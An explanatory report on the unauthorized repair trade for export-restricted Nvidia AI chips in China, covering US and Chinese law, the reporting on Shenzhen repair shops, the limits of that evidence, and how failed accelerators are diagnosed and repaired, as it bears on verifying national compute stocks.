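# Repair of smuggled Nvidia AI chips in China, and what it shows about undeclared stocks

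## Why broken Nvidia chips in China cannot go back to Nvidia

Nvidia, an American company, designs the chips most AI developers use to train and run their models. Since 2022 the US government has barred exports of Nvidia's most powerful chips to China, but smugglers have taken large numbers of them there. These chips eventually fail, and Nvidia does not service smuggled ones, so a small gray market for repairs has grown in China, run by firms that neither Nvidia nor the server makers have authorized. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from a July 2025 Reuters investigation, which ran on BNN Bloomberg as *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms*. The repairs matter for AI governance because they keep chips in use, and a government that wants to limit AI computing has to know how many chips are running.

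### The warranty route

Nvidia cannot legally supply repairs or replacements for restricted products in China, BNN Bloomberg reported. If an H100, one of the Nvidia chips that US law bars from China, fails in a data center near Shanghai, its owner therefore cannot send it back under warranty. An owner in Germany could make a warranty return, known in the trade as a return merchandise authorization (RMA), and Nvidia would usually replace the chip. The warranty normally lasts three years, according to Reuters' sources.

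The H100 is an AI accelerator, a processor built for the repetitive arithmetic that AI models need. The processor and its memory sit side by side in one package, which is mounted on a removable board called a module. Below, "chip" means one complete accelerator. Eight modules usually share one server, a cabinet-mounted computer that also holds ordinary processors, fans and power supplies. Software for training large models often spreads its work over all eight, so one dead module can put the whole server out of use until someone replaces or repairs the module.

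Replacing a broken chip is expensive. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, a close relative of the H100, according to a single source in *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne. That was about three times the price a year earlier, and equals about 750,000 yuan per chip, including its share of the server. Prices for older servers have also risen. Those with the five-year-old A100 were priced at up to $82,000, triple their former price, according to James (2026), *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*. An owner who cannot use a warranty and does not want to pay such prices has good reason to look for a repairer.

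### The export rules since 2022

In September 2022 US authorities banned the sale to China of two named Nvidia chips: the A100, which had been on the market for more than two years, and its successor, the H100, which had not yet launched. A month later, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the Commerce Department turned the ban into a general rule covering all advanced chips with certain characteristics. In response, Nvidia made slower versions for Chinese customers, the A800 and H800. In October 2023 the department tightened and broadened the rule, which then covered those versions too.

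Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit the new limits. Chinese buyers imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s between the chip's introduction in 2024 and April 2025, when the Commerce Department began requiring a license for that model too. Epoch AI estimates that those imports had as much computing capacity as around 220,000 H100s.

The US government lifted the H20 restriction in July 2025, but few of the chips seem to have reached China since. In August the Trump administration announced that Nvidia could sell the H20 to approved Chinese buyers if the US government received 15 percent of the proceeds. Later that month Nvidia reported no H20 revenue from China for the quarter, and its finance chief, Colette Kress, said the US government had not published a regulation to put the arrangement into effect, according to Fortune (2025). The Chinese government also restricted H20 imports.

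Then came the H200. It belongs to the same Hopper generation as the H100, and the United States had barred it from China until President Trump agreed in December 2025 to let approved customers buy it. On January 13, 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, set out what an applicant must accept:

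- The sales may not materially delay orders from US customers or take factory capacity away from them.
- Total shipments to China may not exceed half of equivalent shipments to US users.
- The seller must identify the downstream users, restrict resale and keep unauthorized outsiders from using the chips remotely.
- The chips must pass through a testing laboratory in the United States, which lets the government collect a 25 percent tariff.

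By December 2026 this opening had nearly closed, and both governments and Nvidia had contributed to that. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Beijing, which wants its companies to rely on domestic chips, let in only a small number of H200s. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported in August that most of each company's US-licensed allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland. Reuters' sources said, in a story carried by AsiaOne, that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in early November, while several large internet companies had received roughly 10,000 each.

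On November 17 Kress, by then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China. It had sold $2.4 billion worth in the quarter ending October 25. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

Chinese companies can also rent Nvidia chips located in other countries, where broken modules don't raise these difficulties. That option has narrowed too, if Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) is correct that US rules issued on November 16 bar advanced chips from foreign data centers that serve Chinese customers remotely. Tang and Tran had pointed out in February that tighter control of remote access could push buyers back toward owning chips, in some cases smuggled ones. More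 smuggled chips in China would mean more breakdowns that Nvidia cannot help with.

### Four kinds of Nvidia chip in China

This history has left Chinese data centers with chips of four different legal standings. All of them can break.

- Chips sold before a ban. An A100 that reached a Chinese customer before September 2022 was an ordinary lawful export. So was an A800 or H800 delivered before the October 2023 rule took effect.
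- Export-compliant models. Nvidia built these to stay inside the limits of the day. The H20 is the best known. A newer one is the RTX Pro 5500, a less powerful graphics card; ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million of them in 2026, according to AsiaOne.
- Licensed chips. These are the H200s that Nvidia sold to approved buyers under the January 2026 rule.
- Smuggled chips. These reached the mainland in breach of US export controls, whatever their status under Chinese law. They include H100s and chips of the newer Blackwell generation, such as the B200.

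Nvidia no longer disputes that smuggling happens. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips, but maintained that the company had complied with the rules (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

An H100 in a mainland data center is almost certainly smuggled, because US authorities banned exports of the chip to China before its launch. It is harder to tell whether an A100 was smuggled. It could have entered China lawfully in 2021 and changed hands since, or a smuggler could have brought it in last year, and it would look the same to a repairer either way. Beihang University in Beijing gave notice in March 2026 that it had bought a workstation with four A100s, and the Harbin Institute of Technology had announced a system with eight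 in July 2025. Both have close ties to the Chinese military and are on US export blacklists. DW's *北航、哈工大等近期入手搭载敏感、高端AI芯片的超微服务器* (2026), which relays Reuters' findings, says the origin of the machines is unclear.

The H200 now has the same ambiguity. An H200 that a broker carried into China in 2024 still counts as smuggled despite the later change of policy, while one that Tencent received under a license does not. AsiaOne also reports that small quantities of H200s have entered the mainland through intermediaries and indirect routes, and these are harder to classify. Such a chip may have a valid US license but no Chinese import approval. It may also have ended up with a buyer whom the license does not cover, which would breach US rules.

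### What US law allows Nvidia to repair

The Export Administration Regulations, the Commerce Department's rules for goods with both civilian and military uses, cover repairs and continue to apply to a product after its sale. In the words of US government guidance, "the law follows the goods". *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites this phrase to explain why a foreign reseller can be liable as well as the American exporter.

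The most important provision for a smuggled chip is General Prohibition Ten. Under it, anyone who knows that a violation has occurred, or is about to occur, in connection with an item may not sell, buy, transport, store, use or "otherwise service" that item. Nvidia would therefore commit a violation of its own if it knowingly repaired a smuggled H100, even if it had played no part in the smuggling.

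When chips pass through distributors and resellers, Nvidia and the server makers are not responsible for what happens afterwards unless they know that the reseller intends to divert them. But Avellar and Grunewald explain that "red flags" in a transaction create a duty to inquire, and that an exporter may not deliberately avoid relevant information. They are writing about sales, but the same reasoning applies to returns. A warranty claim for an H100 with a return address in Shenzhen is an obvious red flag, so even a manufacturer that knew nothing when it sold the chip would have to ask questions when it came back. The owner also has reason not to send it, since the claim would give Nvidia a serial number that could be traced to the supplier.

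Read literally, General Prohibition Ten also covers a repairer in Shenzhen, at least one who knows how the chip got there. US authorities can fine a foreign firm on their own, but a criminal case requires an arrest and usually an extradition, and neither is realistic for a workshop in mainland China. The prohibition therefore deters Nvidia, which has a great deal to lose, much more than it deters the repair shops.

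The same regulations contain an exception for repairs, called License Exception RPL. It allows a company to send one-for-one replacement parts abroad without a new license to repair equipment that was lawfully exported from the United States or lawfully re-exported. A smuggled chip does not qualify, because its export was not lawful.

An A100 sold before the ban was exported legally, so General Prohibition Ten does not apply to it, and the exception's general terms could cover parts for it. BNN Bloomberg reports a broader bar that covers "restricted products in China" regardless of when they were sold. That looks too broad for the oldest A100s under the wording of the regulations, though this is a reading of the general terms and not a ruling from the Commerce Department. Even if the exception covers these chips, organizations on the US blacklist, such as the two universities, generally cannot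 use it. If an A100 was delivered just before the ban, its three-year warranty ended around September 2025, so Nvidia no longer owes the owner a free replacement even where it could lawfully provide one.

Licensed H200s should have the best chance of being repaired or replaced by Nvidia. None of the license conditions that Tang and Tran list forbids repair, and General Prohibition Ten does not apply to a chip whose sale and use comply with the license, so Nvidia is presumably allowed to support them. Chinese owners can be less sure of getting a replacement. A module sent out of the mainland for repair has to clear Chinese import controls on its return, and Nvidia, which would have to supply any new unit, has stopped shipping the product. H20s also face the Chinese import controls.

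In a statement quoted by Tom's Hardware, Nvidia called diversion to China "a losing proposition across the board" and said it provides no service or support for smuggled systems. A spokesperson had earlier told Reuters that using restricted products without approved support was "a nonstarter, both technically and economically". Nvidia has an interest in saying so, because lawmakers are asking whether it does enough to stop smuggling. Its claim that it withholds service is consistent with the law, but its suggestion that smuggled chips are not worth running is hard to reconcile with the fact that customers pay to repair them.

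### What Chinese law allows

Buying, selling and repairing Nvidia chips restricted by US export controls is not illegal in China, according to BNN Bloomberg. Epoch AI also says that selling them is not illegal there. So universities can announce their purchases in public notices, and repair firms can advertise on social media.

China's tolerance has limits. Chinese officials decide which chips may enter the country, and James links the jump in A100 prices to both a customs freeze and a crackdown on smuggling. A chip can face problems at the Chinese border and still be lawful to sell or repair once it is inside. People in the trade do not seem to feel entirely safe, as Reuters' sources asked for anonymity to avoid attention from either government.

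### Why the chips matter for a declaration

If several states agreed to limit the computing power they devote to AI, each would have to formally declare the chips it holds and where they are, and the others would want to check. They would probably start with Nvidia's sales records, export licenses and customs filings. These records give at least a starting figure for the chips that Nvidia sold lawfully to Chinese customers.

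The paperwork for smuggled chips shows them in the country where the seller thought they were going, perhaps Malaysia or Singapore, and not in China. Someone may have worked to keep the records wrong. Avellar and Grunewald describe a case in which US prosecutors allege that men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro set out dummy servers with copied serial-number stickers, so that inspectors would find the expected machines in place after the real ones had gone to China. Avellar and Grunewald also observe that diversion would complicate checks on any future international agreement, because the chips are hard to trace or recover. Proposals such as the Chip Security Act, a US bill that would require location checks on exported chips, are meant to address that difficulty.

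Even accurate export records only add up what a company has shipped over the years and do not show how many chips still work, as Avellar and Grunewald note of the filings that the US government holds. An inspector who wanted a current figure would have to assume how long chips last, and repair extends that time.

Owning a smuggled chip is not illegal in China, so the Chinese government could order its companies and universities to report what they have and include the total in its declaration. But other states would have few records to check that total against, and the quantity is large. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers had brought in about 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's AI computing capacity.

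## What reporters found in the repair shops

Two repair firms in Shenzhen, the electronics hub next to Hong Kong, gave Reuters most of its information about the trade in July 2025. Neither wanted to be named. Both said they mainly fix H100s, along with A100s and "a range of other chips", BNN Bloomberg reported. They also said around a dozen small companies now offer the same service.

One of the two firms had repaired Nvidia's gaming cards for 15 years before it took on AI chips. Some of the skills carry over, because a gaming card, the circuit board that draws the graphics in a PC, has a processor similar to the ones in AI accelerators. Orders for AI chips grew so quickly that the owners set up a separate company to handle them. The other firm used to rent out GPUs and switched to repairing them in 2025, though Reuters doesn't say why.

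| | Former gaming-card repairer | Former rental firm |
|---|---|---|
| Started on AI chips | Late 2024 | 2025 |
| Stated monthly maximum | 500 chips | 200 chips |
| Price per repair | 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800), depending on the fault | About 10 percent of the chip's original selling price |

These prices are low compared with the price of a new server. Industry sources told Reuters that a server with eight H20s, which Nvidia could by then sell in China again, would probably cost more than 1 million yuan. Repairing all eight chips in an existing server would cost at most 160,000 yuan. The H20 is also a poor substitute for some buyers, because Nvidia designed it for inference (running a finished model) and companies that train large models would rather have H100s.

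Reuters listed the usual services as software testing, fan repair, finding and fixing faults in circuit boards and GPU memory, and replacing broken parts. Data-center accelerators normally have no fans and rely on the server's, so a shop that repairs fans is either working on whole servers or still taking in gaming cards. Reuters does not explain how the firms count these jobs, which could be part of the 500 a month.

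The former gaming-card repairer also has a room with space for 256 servers, where it recreates a customer's data center to test repaired chips. Reuters got this detail from the firm's social media advertising, and nothing in the story indicates that a reporter visited either shop.

### The shop that GamersNexus filmed

GamersNexus, an American outlet that reviews computer hardware, got inside a repair shop. Its editor in chief, Steve Burke, spent about three weeks in Hong Kong, mainland China and Taiwan in 2025, tracing how restricted Nvidia products reach Chinese users. That August, GamersNexus released the resulting film, *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET*, which runs for more than three hours.

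In Burke's account, someone abroad sells a GPU to a buyer, a courier carries it into China, a middleman stores it in a warehouse, and a local dealer finds the user. A repairer, whom Burke calls the "fixer", sometimes works on the card before the user gets it. The fixer may mend a card that failed a factory's quality check, or add memory to make it appeal to AI users. In the Reuters story, by contrast, some of the repair customers' chips had been running around the clock for years.

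In Shenzhen, a dealer named Vincent took the crew to a relative who sells capacitors, transistors and other small components to factories and repair shops. The crew then took a train for nearly six hours to Zhengzhou, in central China, to see the repairs. The owner of the repair shop there, who goes by Brother Zhang, gets customers through the repair videos he posts on the Chinese site Bilibili.

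Zhang's staff test about 50 cards a day. They strip good components from dead boards for later jobs. One of their main repairs is replacing the processor, which Zhang described as the easy part.

While Burke watched, the staff rebuilt an RTX 4090, a gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Its board already had six repair steps marked on it, and they expected it to fail again. They moved the processor and memory to a new board and added enough memory chips to reach 48 gigabytes, a version Nvidia has never sold. The job took about two hours, and the card worked when first switched on. Zhang put the success rate at about 99 percent. He said the finished cards sell for a little over 20,000 yuan, and that some customers order 10 or 20 at a time to run language models.

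Everything the crew filmed on Zhang's workbench concerns gaming cards. Viewers could easily miss this, because the United States also restricts exports of one gaming card, the RTX 4090, to China. When Burke talks about repairers who salvage silicon from the dead boards of banned GPUs, the card on screen is a 4090, not an H100. In a written version of the film, GamersNexus describes such businesses as ordinary repair shops that "happen to sometimes work on export-controlled GPUs".

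The film is still useful evidence about the wider trade because it shows that a Chinese workshop can move a processor from a worn-out board to another and have it running the same afternoon, using parts that are easy to buy. In an interview for ChinaTalk's *How GPUs Get Smuggled to China*, Burke said he realized only while editing that such shops keep restricted chips in circulation without intending anything illicit. He also said he knew of no American shop that modifies memory this way.

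Zhang's 99 percent figure is weak evidence of how often H100 repairs succeed. An H100's memory and processor share one package, so a technician can't remove one memory chip and solder on another, as Zhang's staff do on other GPUs.

### Data-center chips in Hong Kong

The film's material on data-center chips comes mainly from Hong Kong, where the US restrictions also apply. Vinci Chow, a senior lecturer in economics at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, built his department's computing cluster, which has about 30 A100-class chips. He told Burke that the department obtained them legally before the ban.

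At least one of those A100s was originally a server module. Someone had converted it into a plug-in card, which fits a slot in an ordinary computer, and put it in the same casing as Nvidia's own cards. It looks identical to them from the outside, but the software still identifies it as a module.

Chow also has a converted A100 with a broken link, one of the connections that pass data directly between neighboring chips. He guesses that it failed a factory inspection and somebody assembled it from spare parts. It cost less than a fully working one, and the fault doesn't matter to a researcher who needs only one chip. Burke told ChinaTalk that it appeared to have come from defective units or spares. Neither man traced its origin. If they are right, workshops can add to the number of working chips by salvaging factory rejects as well as by repairing chips that failed in use.

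Burke asked Chow what happens when a smuggled chip breaks. Chow said that university rules require a warranty, so suppliers promise one. They are fairly confident they can honor it for a single plug-in card, because they can replace a faulty card with a new one and move cards across borders one at a time. They will sign the same warranty for a complete eight-chip server, but cannot guarantee that they will honor it.

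This suggests that local repair matters most to people who own whole servers, since a supplier can more easily replace a single card. The inference is tentative because Chow was describing what sellers had told him and gave no example of a swap that had taken place. His account also suggests that resellers may offer some service for diverted products, although Nvidia has said such products get none.

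### How good the evidence is

The evidence that firms in China repair H100s is solid. Two firms told Reuters that they do, and one of them advertises its facilities. GamersNexus separately filmed a shop with closely related skills and met people who supply parts to such shops. A firm that mostly repairs H100s is almost certainly handling smuggled chips.

The repair prices are believable too. If 10,000 to 20,000 yuan is about a tenth of a chip's original price, the chip sold for 100,000 to 200,000 yuan, or roughly $14,000 to $28,000. Chow told GamersNexus that an aging A100 would cost almost $20,000 in 2025 and an H200 about $30,000. The two firms' repair prices are therefore consistent with each other and with the market, though it is unclear whether "original selling price" means the price abroad or the price a smuggler charged in China.

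The number of firms is much less certain. "Around a dozen" is an estimate by two competitors, and Reuters does not explain how they arrived at it. They may have missed small workshops, or technicians who work inside a data center and never advertise. They may also have counted firms that list AI chips among their services but rarely repair them.

The monthly figures need even more care, because a firm that can repair "up to" 200 chips a month might repair 200, or 60. Reuters wrote that the larger firm "now repairs up to 500", which could mean its capacity or its best month so far. If it repaired 500 a month at the quoted prices, it would take in 5 to 10 million yuan a month. That is plausible for a specialist business, but Reuters cites no accounts or order books to confirm it.

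The test room may also have more capacity than the firm uses. With eight chips in each of 256 servers, it would hold 2,048 chips, four times the most that the firm says it repairs in a month. Even at the price of H20 servers, filling it would cost more than 250 million yuan, at least two years of the firm's maximum income. Customers may send in their own servers, and some racks may hold cheaper machines, either of which could lower that cost. But the firm most likely has room for 256 servers and runs far fewer.

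Because the firms are anonymous, nobody outside Reuters can check their claims or ask them a year later how business is going. But a firm that readers cannot identify wins no customers by exaggerating, so the quotes deserve somewhat more trust than the advertising.

The story also includes no data-center operators describing what was wrong with their chips or whether the repairs worked. Reuters gives no success rate for either firm and doesn't report how long repaired chips last. A shop could truthfully say it handled 500 chips whether it revived 300 of them or 490.

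### How 500 a month became "tens of thousands"

Most later articles about the shops repeat the Reuters story, so their number doesn't make it more reliable. Several also changed its details. The Decoder's *Reuters says at least a dozen Shenzhen firms repair banned Nvidia H100* changed "around a dozen" companies to "at least a dozen" and placed them all in Shenzhen, where Reuters had placed only its two sources. Wccftech's *Booming China NVIDIA AI GPU Repair Shops Charge As Much As $2,400* gives a top price $400 below the one in the Reuters story. Thubron writes in *China sees surge in Nvidia AI chip repair businesses despite export bans* that the firms are making a fortune, but Reuters reported nothing about profits.

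The biggest change came in TechRadar's *Potentially tens of thousands of faulty Nvidia AI chips*. Its writer, Wayne Williams, started with the firm that repairs up to 500 chips a month, added that "roughly 12 similar firms" operate year-round, and concluded that the total could be tens of thousands of chips a year. He did not print the calculation, but 500 chips a month at each of 12 firms would come to 72,000 a year.

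That calculation holds only if every firm is as large as the bigger of the two Reuters interviewed and works at its maximum all year. The first condition is false, because the former rental firm can repair at most 200 chips a month. Together the two firms could repair at most 700 chips a month, or 8,400 a year. Nobody has published a figure for the other ten or so.

The total depends almost entirely on what one assumes about those ten:

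- If each could repair 20 chips a month, the whole trade could handle 10,800 a year.
- If each could repair 200, it could handle 32,400.
- If each could repair 500, it could handle 68,400.

All three totals assume that every shop is always full. If the shops were half full, the lowest total would fall to 5,400. Tens of thousands of repairs a year is therefore possible, but that figure is Williams's extrapolation, not a Reuters finding. He qualified it with "could" and "potentially".

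Williams's headline also describes repairs as "faulty chips", but one chip can account for several repairs. The 4090 on Zhang's bench had been through six repair steps, and a shop that logged each step as a separate job would have counted that card six times. Williams then uses "tens of thousands" again for the aging A100s and older GPUs in China that have yet to fail, a number Reuters doesn't give either.

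### Which chips the shops repair

Reuters gives no breakdown by model. The firms "predominantly" fix H100s, but that could mean 55 percent of their work or 95 percent. The "range of other chips" might include lawfully sold A800s, H800s and H20s, or gaming cards that customers use for AI. So a firm's total repairs can't be treated as a count of smuggled chips, even if most of the chips it repairs were smuggled.

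The reporting has a larger gap on newer models. Neither Reuters nor GamersNexus describes anyone repairing an H200, a B200 or a B300, and no published account from 2026 is known to describe such a repair. The Reuters story mentions the B200 only as a product traders sell. Customers were turning to it in mid-2025, when a server with eight sold for more than 3 million yuan. Nvidia's still newer B300 has since turned up too, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*.

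The reports published in 2026 concern gaming cards. Fox and Lion's *Chinese Factories Convert RTX 5090 Graphics Cards for AI* (2026) summarizes an October article about a leaked video, in which workshops move the processors and memory of RTX 5090s onto cards that fit AI servers. The article bases its estimate of thousands of conversions a day on that footage. If the estimate is roughly correct, this business is much larger than the repair of data-center chips, but the workshops are not repairing failed accelerators. Nasir's *RTX 5060 Ti survives car crash after being bent in half* covers the repair of another gaming card, by a man whom readers recognized from the GamersNexus film.

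Shops may be repairing newer chips despite the lack of reports. Many of those chips are young, and a shop that has learned to fix a B200 may prefer not to tell a journalist. But the prices Reuters collected hint that repairers were still working mostly on older models in July 2025. The former gaming-card repairer charged at most 20,000 yuan, while a tenth of a B200's price, including its share of the server, would have been at least 37,500 yuan.

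The start of the trade is also poorly documented. Reuters dates its rapid growth to late 2024, but bases this on what people in the business recalled in summer 2025. Neither Reuters nor GamersNexus gives a 2024 repair count that would show how fast the trade had grown.

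## How a failed accelerator is diagnosed and repaired

No published study describes how the Shenzhen shops repair an H100, but diagnosis is well documented. Anyone with a faulty H100 can examine it with the same Nvidia software, and server makers publish instructions for removing it from the server. The best guides to the soldering are the GamersNexus film, one repair company's advertising and general electronics practice.

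### Reading the error log

Suppose a server with eight H100s stops in the middle of a training run. Its log probably contains an Xid, a numbered error message from the driver, which is the software that lets the operating system control the GPU. NVIDIA's *XID Errors* (2024) explains the numbers. These are the most useful to a repairer:

| Xid | What happened | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| 13, 31 | A program attempted something invalid, such as reading past the end of an array | Usually the program, rarely the hardware |
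| 48 | The GPU found a memory error it could not correct | Memory, if the error keeps returning |
| 63, 64 | The GPU recorded the replacement of a bad memory row (63) or failed to record it (64) | Memory and its remaining spare rows |
| 74 | A link to another GPU or to a switch chip failed | The link, or the device at its other end |
| 79 | The server lost contact with the GPU | The server connection, then the GPU and driver |
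| 94, 95 | The GPU contained a memory error (94) or failed to contain it (95) | Memory |
| 119, 120 | The GPU's built-in management processor stopped responding or hit an error | A reset or power cycle, then further tests |

An Xid error code rarely proves what is broken. Corrupted memory can trigger almost any of the codes, and a healthy GPU may log Xid 74 only because a GPU linked to it has failed. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Xid Errors with the Xid Catalog* therefore tells technicians to keep the whole message, its timestamp and any other codes logged around the same time, and to check the combination against a list of rules that lead to an action, such as restarting the program, resetting the GPU or contacting support. The owner of a smuggled chip can restart the program or reset the GPU but has no official support to contact.

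A reset or reboot often fixes a failed accelerator. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers two and a half years of errors on Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. The management processor was the most vulnerable hardware component in the study. After one error in this processor, the operators needed 23 hours to clear the server of jobs and reboot it, but the reboot fixed the problem.

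### Finding the faulty part

If the error comes back after a reboot, the technician has to work out whether the module or the server is at fault. Lenovo's *H100/H200 GPU problems* shows which physical socket matches each module number the software reports. The usual next step in electronics repair is to swap the suspect module with a healthy one. The module is bad if the fault follows it to the new socket, and the server is bad if the fault stays at the original socket.

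This test can save a customer a lot of money. Dell's *PowerEdge:XE9680*, a support notice for an eight-GPU server, describes GPUs that disappear with Xid error 74 or 79, sometimes return after a power cycle, and then disappear from different slots. An owner could easily think the chips were dead. Dell traces the problem to retimers, small chips that clean up the signals between the GPUs and the rest of the server, and fixes it with a firmware update.

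Removing a module is slow but not especially difficult. Lenovo's *ThinkSystem SR780a V3 GPU 水迴路維修手冊* (2024), a manual for a liquid-cooled server, calls for two people and a hoist that can carry 181 kilograms. They undo sixteen screws to free the cold plate, the metal block that carries heat away from the chip, and sixteen more to free the module. When they put it back together, they tighten the screws in a set order with a torque screwdriver, because uneven pressure could damage the chip.

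Customers can also send a shop the bare module. It doesn't fit an ordinary computer, so the shop needs a compatible server just to switch it on, which is one reason a repairer would want a test room like the one the Shenzhen firm advertises.

### How a chip uses up its spare memory

Some memory faults never reach a repair shop because the GPU works around them. Its memory consists of many banks, each divided into rows of cells. An error-correcting code fixes a single wrong bit. When two bits go wrong together, the code can detect the error but not correct it, so the GPU replaces the row.

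Every memory bank has spare rows to replace faulty ones. NVIDIA's *Row Remapping* explains that the GPU redirects the bad row's address to a spare, leaving no gap in the memory visible to software. The replacement lasts for the life of the GPU but takes effect only after a reset. Until then, the fault can keep causing problems. One memory error on Delta persisted for 17 days during the test period because no monitoring had triggered a reset.

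NVIDIA's *RMA Policy* lists three events that set a failure flag:

- An uncorrectable error occurs in a bank where the GPU has already replaced eight rows for such errors.
- A row that the GPU has already replaced has another uncorrectable error.
- The GPU has already made 512 replacements for uncorrectable errors across its whole memory, and another error occurs.

Nine bad rows in one bank are therefore enough to set the flag, while 400 bad rows spread across many banks may not set it. If Nvidia's field diagnostic tool confirms the flag, the chip qualifies for a warranty return. A shop can read the flag with nvidia-smi, a program that comes with the driver, but can't add spare rows.

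A flagged chip may still work. A100s and H100s can also mark a bad memory address as unusable while they keep running, according to Cui and colleagues. An owner with no warranty could leave a flagged chip on less important work and accept an occasional crash. This would cost less than a repair, but no source describes Chinese operators doing it.

### Firmware, cooling and connectors

The easiest repairs need no new parts for the module. A technician can fix a firmware or driver fault with the right files and a working server, and almost any shop could do the job. The main difficulty is telling such a fault from a hardware failure.

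Overheating is nearly as easy to fix. The blogger vineethac describes H100s that failed a load test because they ran too hot. When the fans ran at full speed, the H100s in several servers passed, so the fault was in the cooling rather than the chips. This was not a permanent fix, because the data center's engineers recommended a lower fan setting for normal operation.

In other cases the repairer replaces a worn-out server fan or the soft material that conducts heat from the chip to its cooler. Lenovo's manual requires new material every time someone removes the cold plate. An independent shop can plausibly do all of this with screwdrivers, alcohol wipes and the correct pads.

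A technician repairs a damaged connector by straightening its pins or soldering on a new connector under a microscope. Ensei, a Hong Kong-registered company that repairs H100s and H200s in Japan, says bent pins, cracked housings and contacts that have lifted off the board are common after repeated insertion. It puts connector work at the lower end of its $2,000 to $8,000 price range. A shop that already repairs gaming cards should have the tools and most of the skills for this work.

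### Power circuits and solder joints

An H100 module draws up to 700 watts. Voltage regulators on the board convert the server's supply to the roughly one volt that the processor needs, using a row of small components called power stages. When a power stage burns out, the module may crash occasionally or not start at all.

In general electronics practice, a technician finds the short circuit with a meter and a thermal camera, removes the burnt component with hot air and solders on a new one. Gaming cards have similar circuits, so independent shops can plausibly make this repair too. But a failing power stage can send too much voltage into the processor and destroy it, in which case new power parts won't revive the module.

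Circuit diagrams make such repairs much quicker. Nvidia doesn't publish them, but some have leaked. In *All GB/s without FLOPS*, the hardware blogger niconiconi describes using leaked A100 diagrams to fix a broken CMP 170HX, a cryptocurrency-mining card built around the A100's processor. Chinese workshops that modify gaming cards probably use information from a 2022 hack of Nvidia, according to TechSpot. Zhang's staff in Zhengzhou told GamersNexus that they can find diagrams for older cards but have to wait for those of the newest models. Repairers may also have to wait for diagrams of newer accelerators.

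Cracked solder joints are harder to deal with. An H100's package sits on a grid of tiny solder balls called a ball grid array (BGA). The package and the board expand by different amounts as they heat up, which can crack the balls over years. Ensei says it finds the fractures by X-ray, then either melts the solder again in place (reflow) or removes the part and gives it new solder balls (reballing).

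The GamersNexus film shows the second method on a gaming card. Zhang's staff heated the processor to 260°C for about five minutes, after which it came off quickly. An H100's package is much larger and sits on a board with more heavy copper, so, going by general practice, the technician probably needs a stronger heater beneath the board and has to keep the package from warping. This suggests that well-equipped shops can reball an H100 but will ruin some.

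Cracks can also form inside the package, where board repair can't reach them. *Module Stress Reduction for 2.5D TSV Based Heterogeneous Package* describes test packages that engineers cycled between -65 and 125°C. The underfill, the hardened resin around the smallest joints, cracked near a corner of the mock processor. The experiment shows where a package can fail, but data centers don't subject chips to such extremes, so it doesn't show how often packages fail in normal use.

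### Why HBM is the hard case

On a gaming card, the memory chips sit on the board around the processor, and a technician can replace one without touching the others. Zhang's staff removed the chips with hot air at almost 400°C, then used a metal template to put new solder balls on eight at a time. Extra chips came from an ordinary online retailer.

The high-bandwidth memory (HBM) inside an H100's package is made of stacks of thin silicon dies. More than 1,000 wires connect the processor to each stack of HBM3E, a newer version of this memory, according to SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall*. A circuit board can't fit that many wires into so small a space, so the manufacturer puts the processor and the stacks on an interposer, a thin layer with much finer wiring.

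The joints between a die and the interposer are correspondingly small, with a typical spacing of 30 to 60 micrometers (*HexaMesh*, 2022), less than the width of many human hairs. *Acceleration of Sparse and Irregular Workloads through Energy-Efficient Stream Extensions* (2026) describes a research processor with HBM whose joints to the circuit board are 650 micrometers apart, which is roughly the scale at which shops reball packages.

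Ensei nevertheless advertises "BGA rework to replace individual HBM stacks". Taken literally, this is wrong, because no ball grid array connects a stack to the interposer. To replace a stack, a technician would have to free it without disturbing the processor beside it, clear the resin from thousands of contacts, and place a new stack to within a few micrometers. The shop would also need a good stack, which it would probably have to cut out of another package.

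The engineering literature gives little reason to think a repair shop can do this. Chip manufacturers have far better equipment, yet *CATCH* (2025), a cost model for packages of this kind, assumes that they discard the whole assembly, including the good dies, when a test reveals a bad die too late. Assembling the parts is hard even the first time. *Embodied Emissions of 2.5D and 3D Scaling in Chipletized GPUs* (2026) estimates that 85.1 percent of units of one large future design would survive package assembly. A shop also cannot repair the stack itself, because one unrecoverable defect in one die ruins the whole stack, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *HBM4 Sticks With Microbumps, Postponing Hybrid Bonding*.

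Ensei may mean something more modest, such as replacing the whole package, which really is BGA rework, or reballing packages whose memory seems to have failed. The memory's data wires stay inside the package, but its power comes up through the board, so a cracked solder joint under the package could cause memory errors that stop after reballing. Ensei publishes no success rates or test results, and a customer whose board it can't fix pays only a $350 diagnostic fee, so it risks little by advertising an ambitious repair. Without better evidence, it is sensible to assume that independent shops do not replace single HBM stacks.

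Notebookcheck (2025) lists HBM replacement among the Shenzhen firms' services and cites Reuters, but the Reuters story mentions only diagnosing and repairing "GPU memory" faults. That could mean reballing or work on gaming cards rather than HBM replacement.

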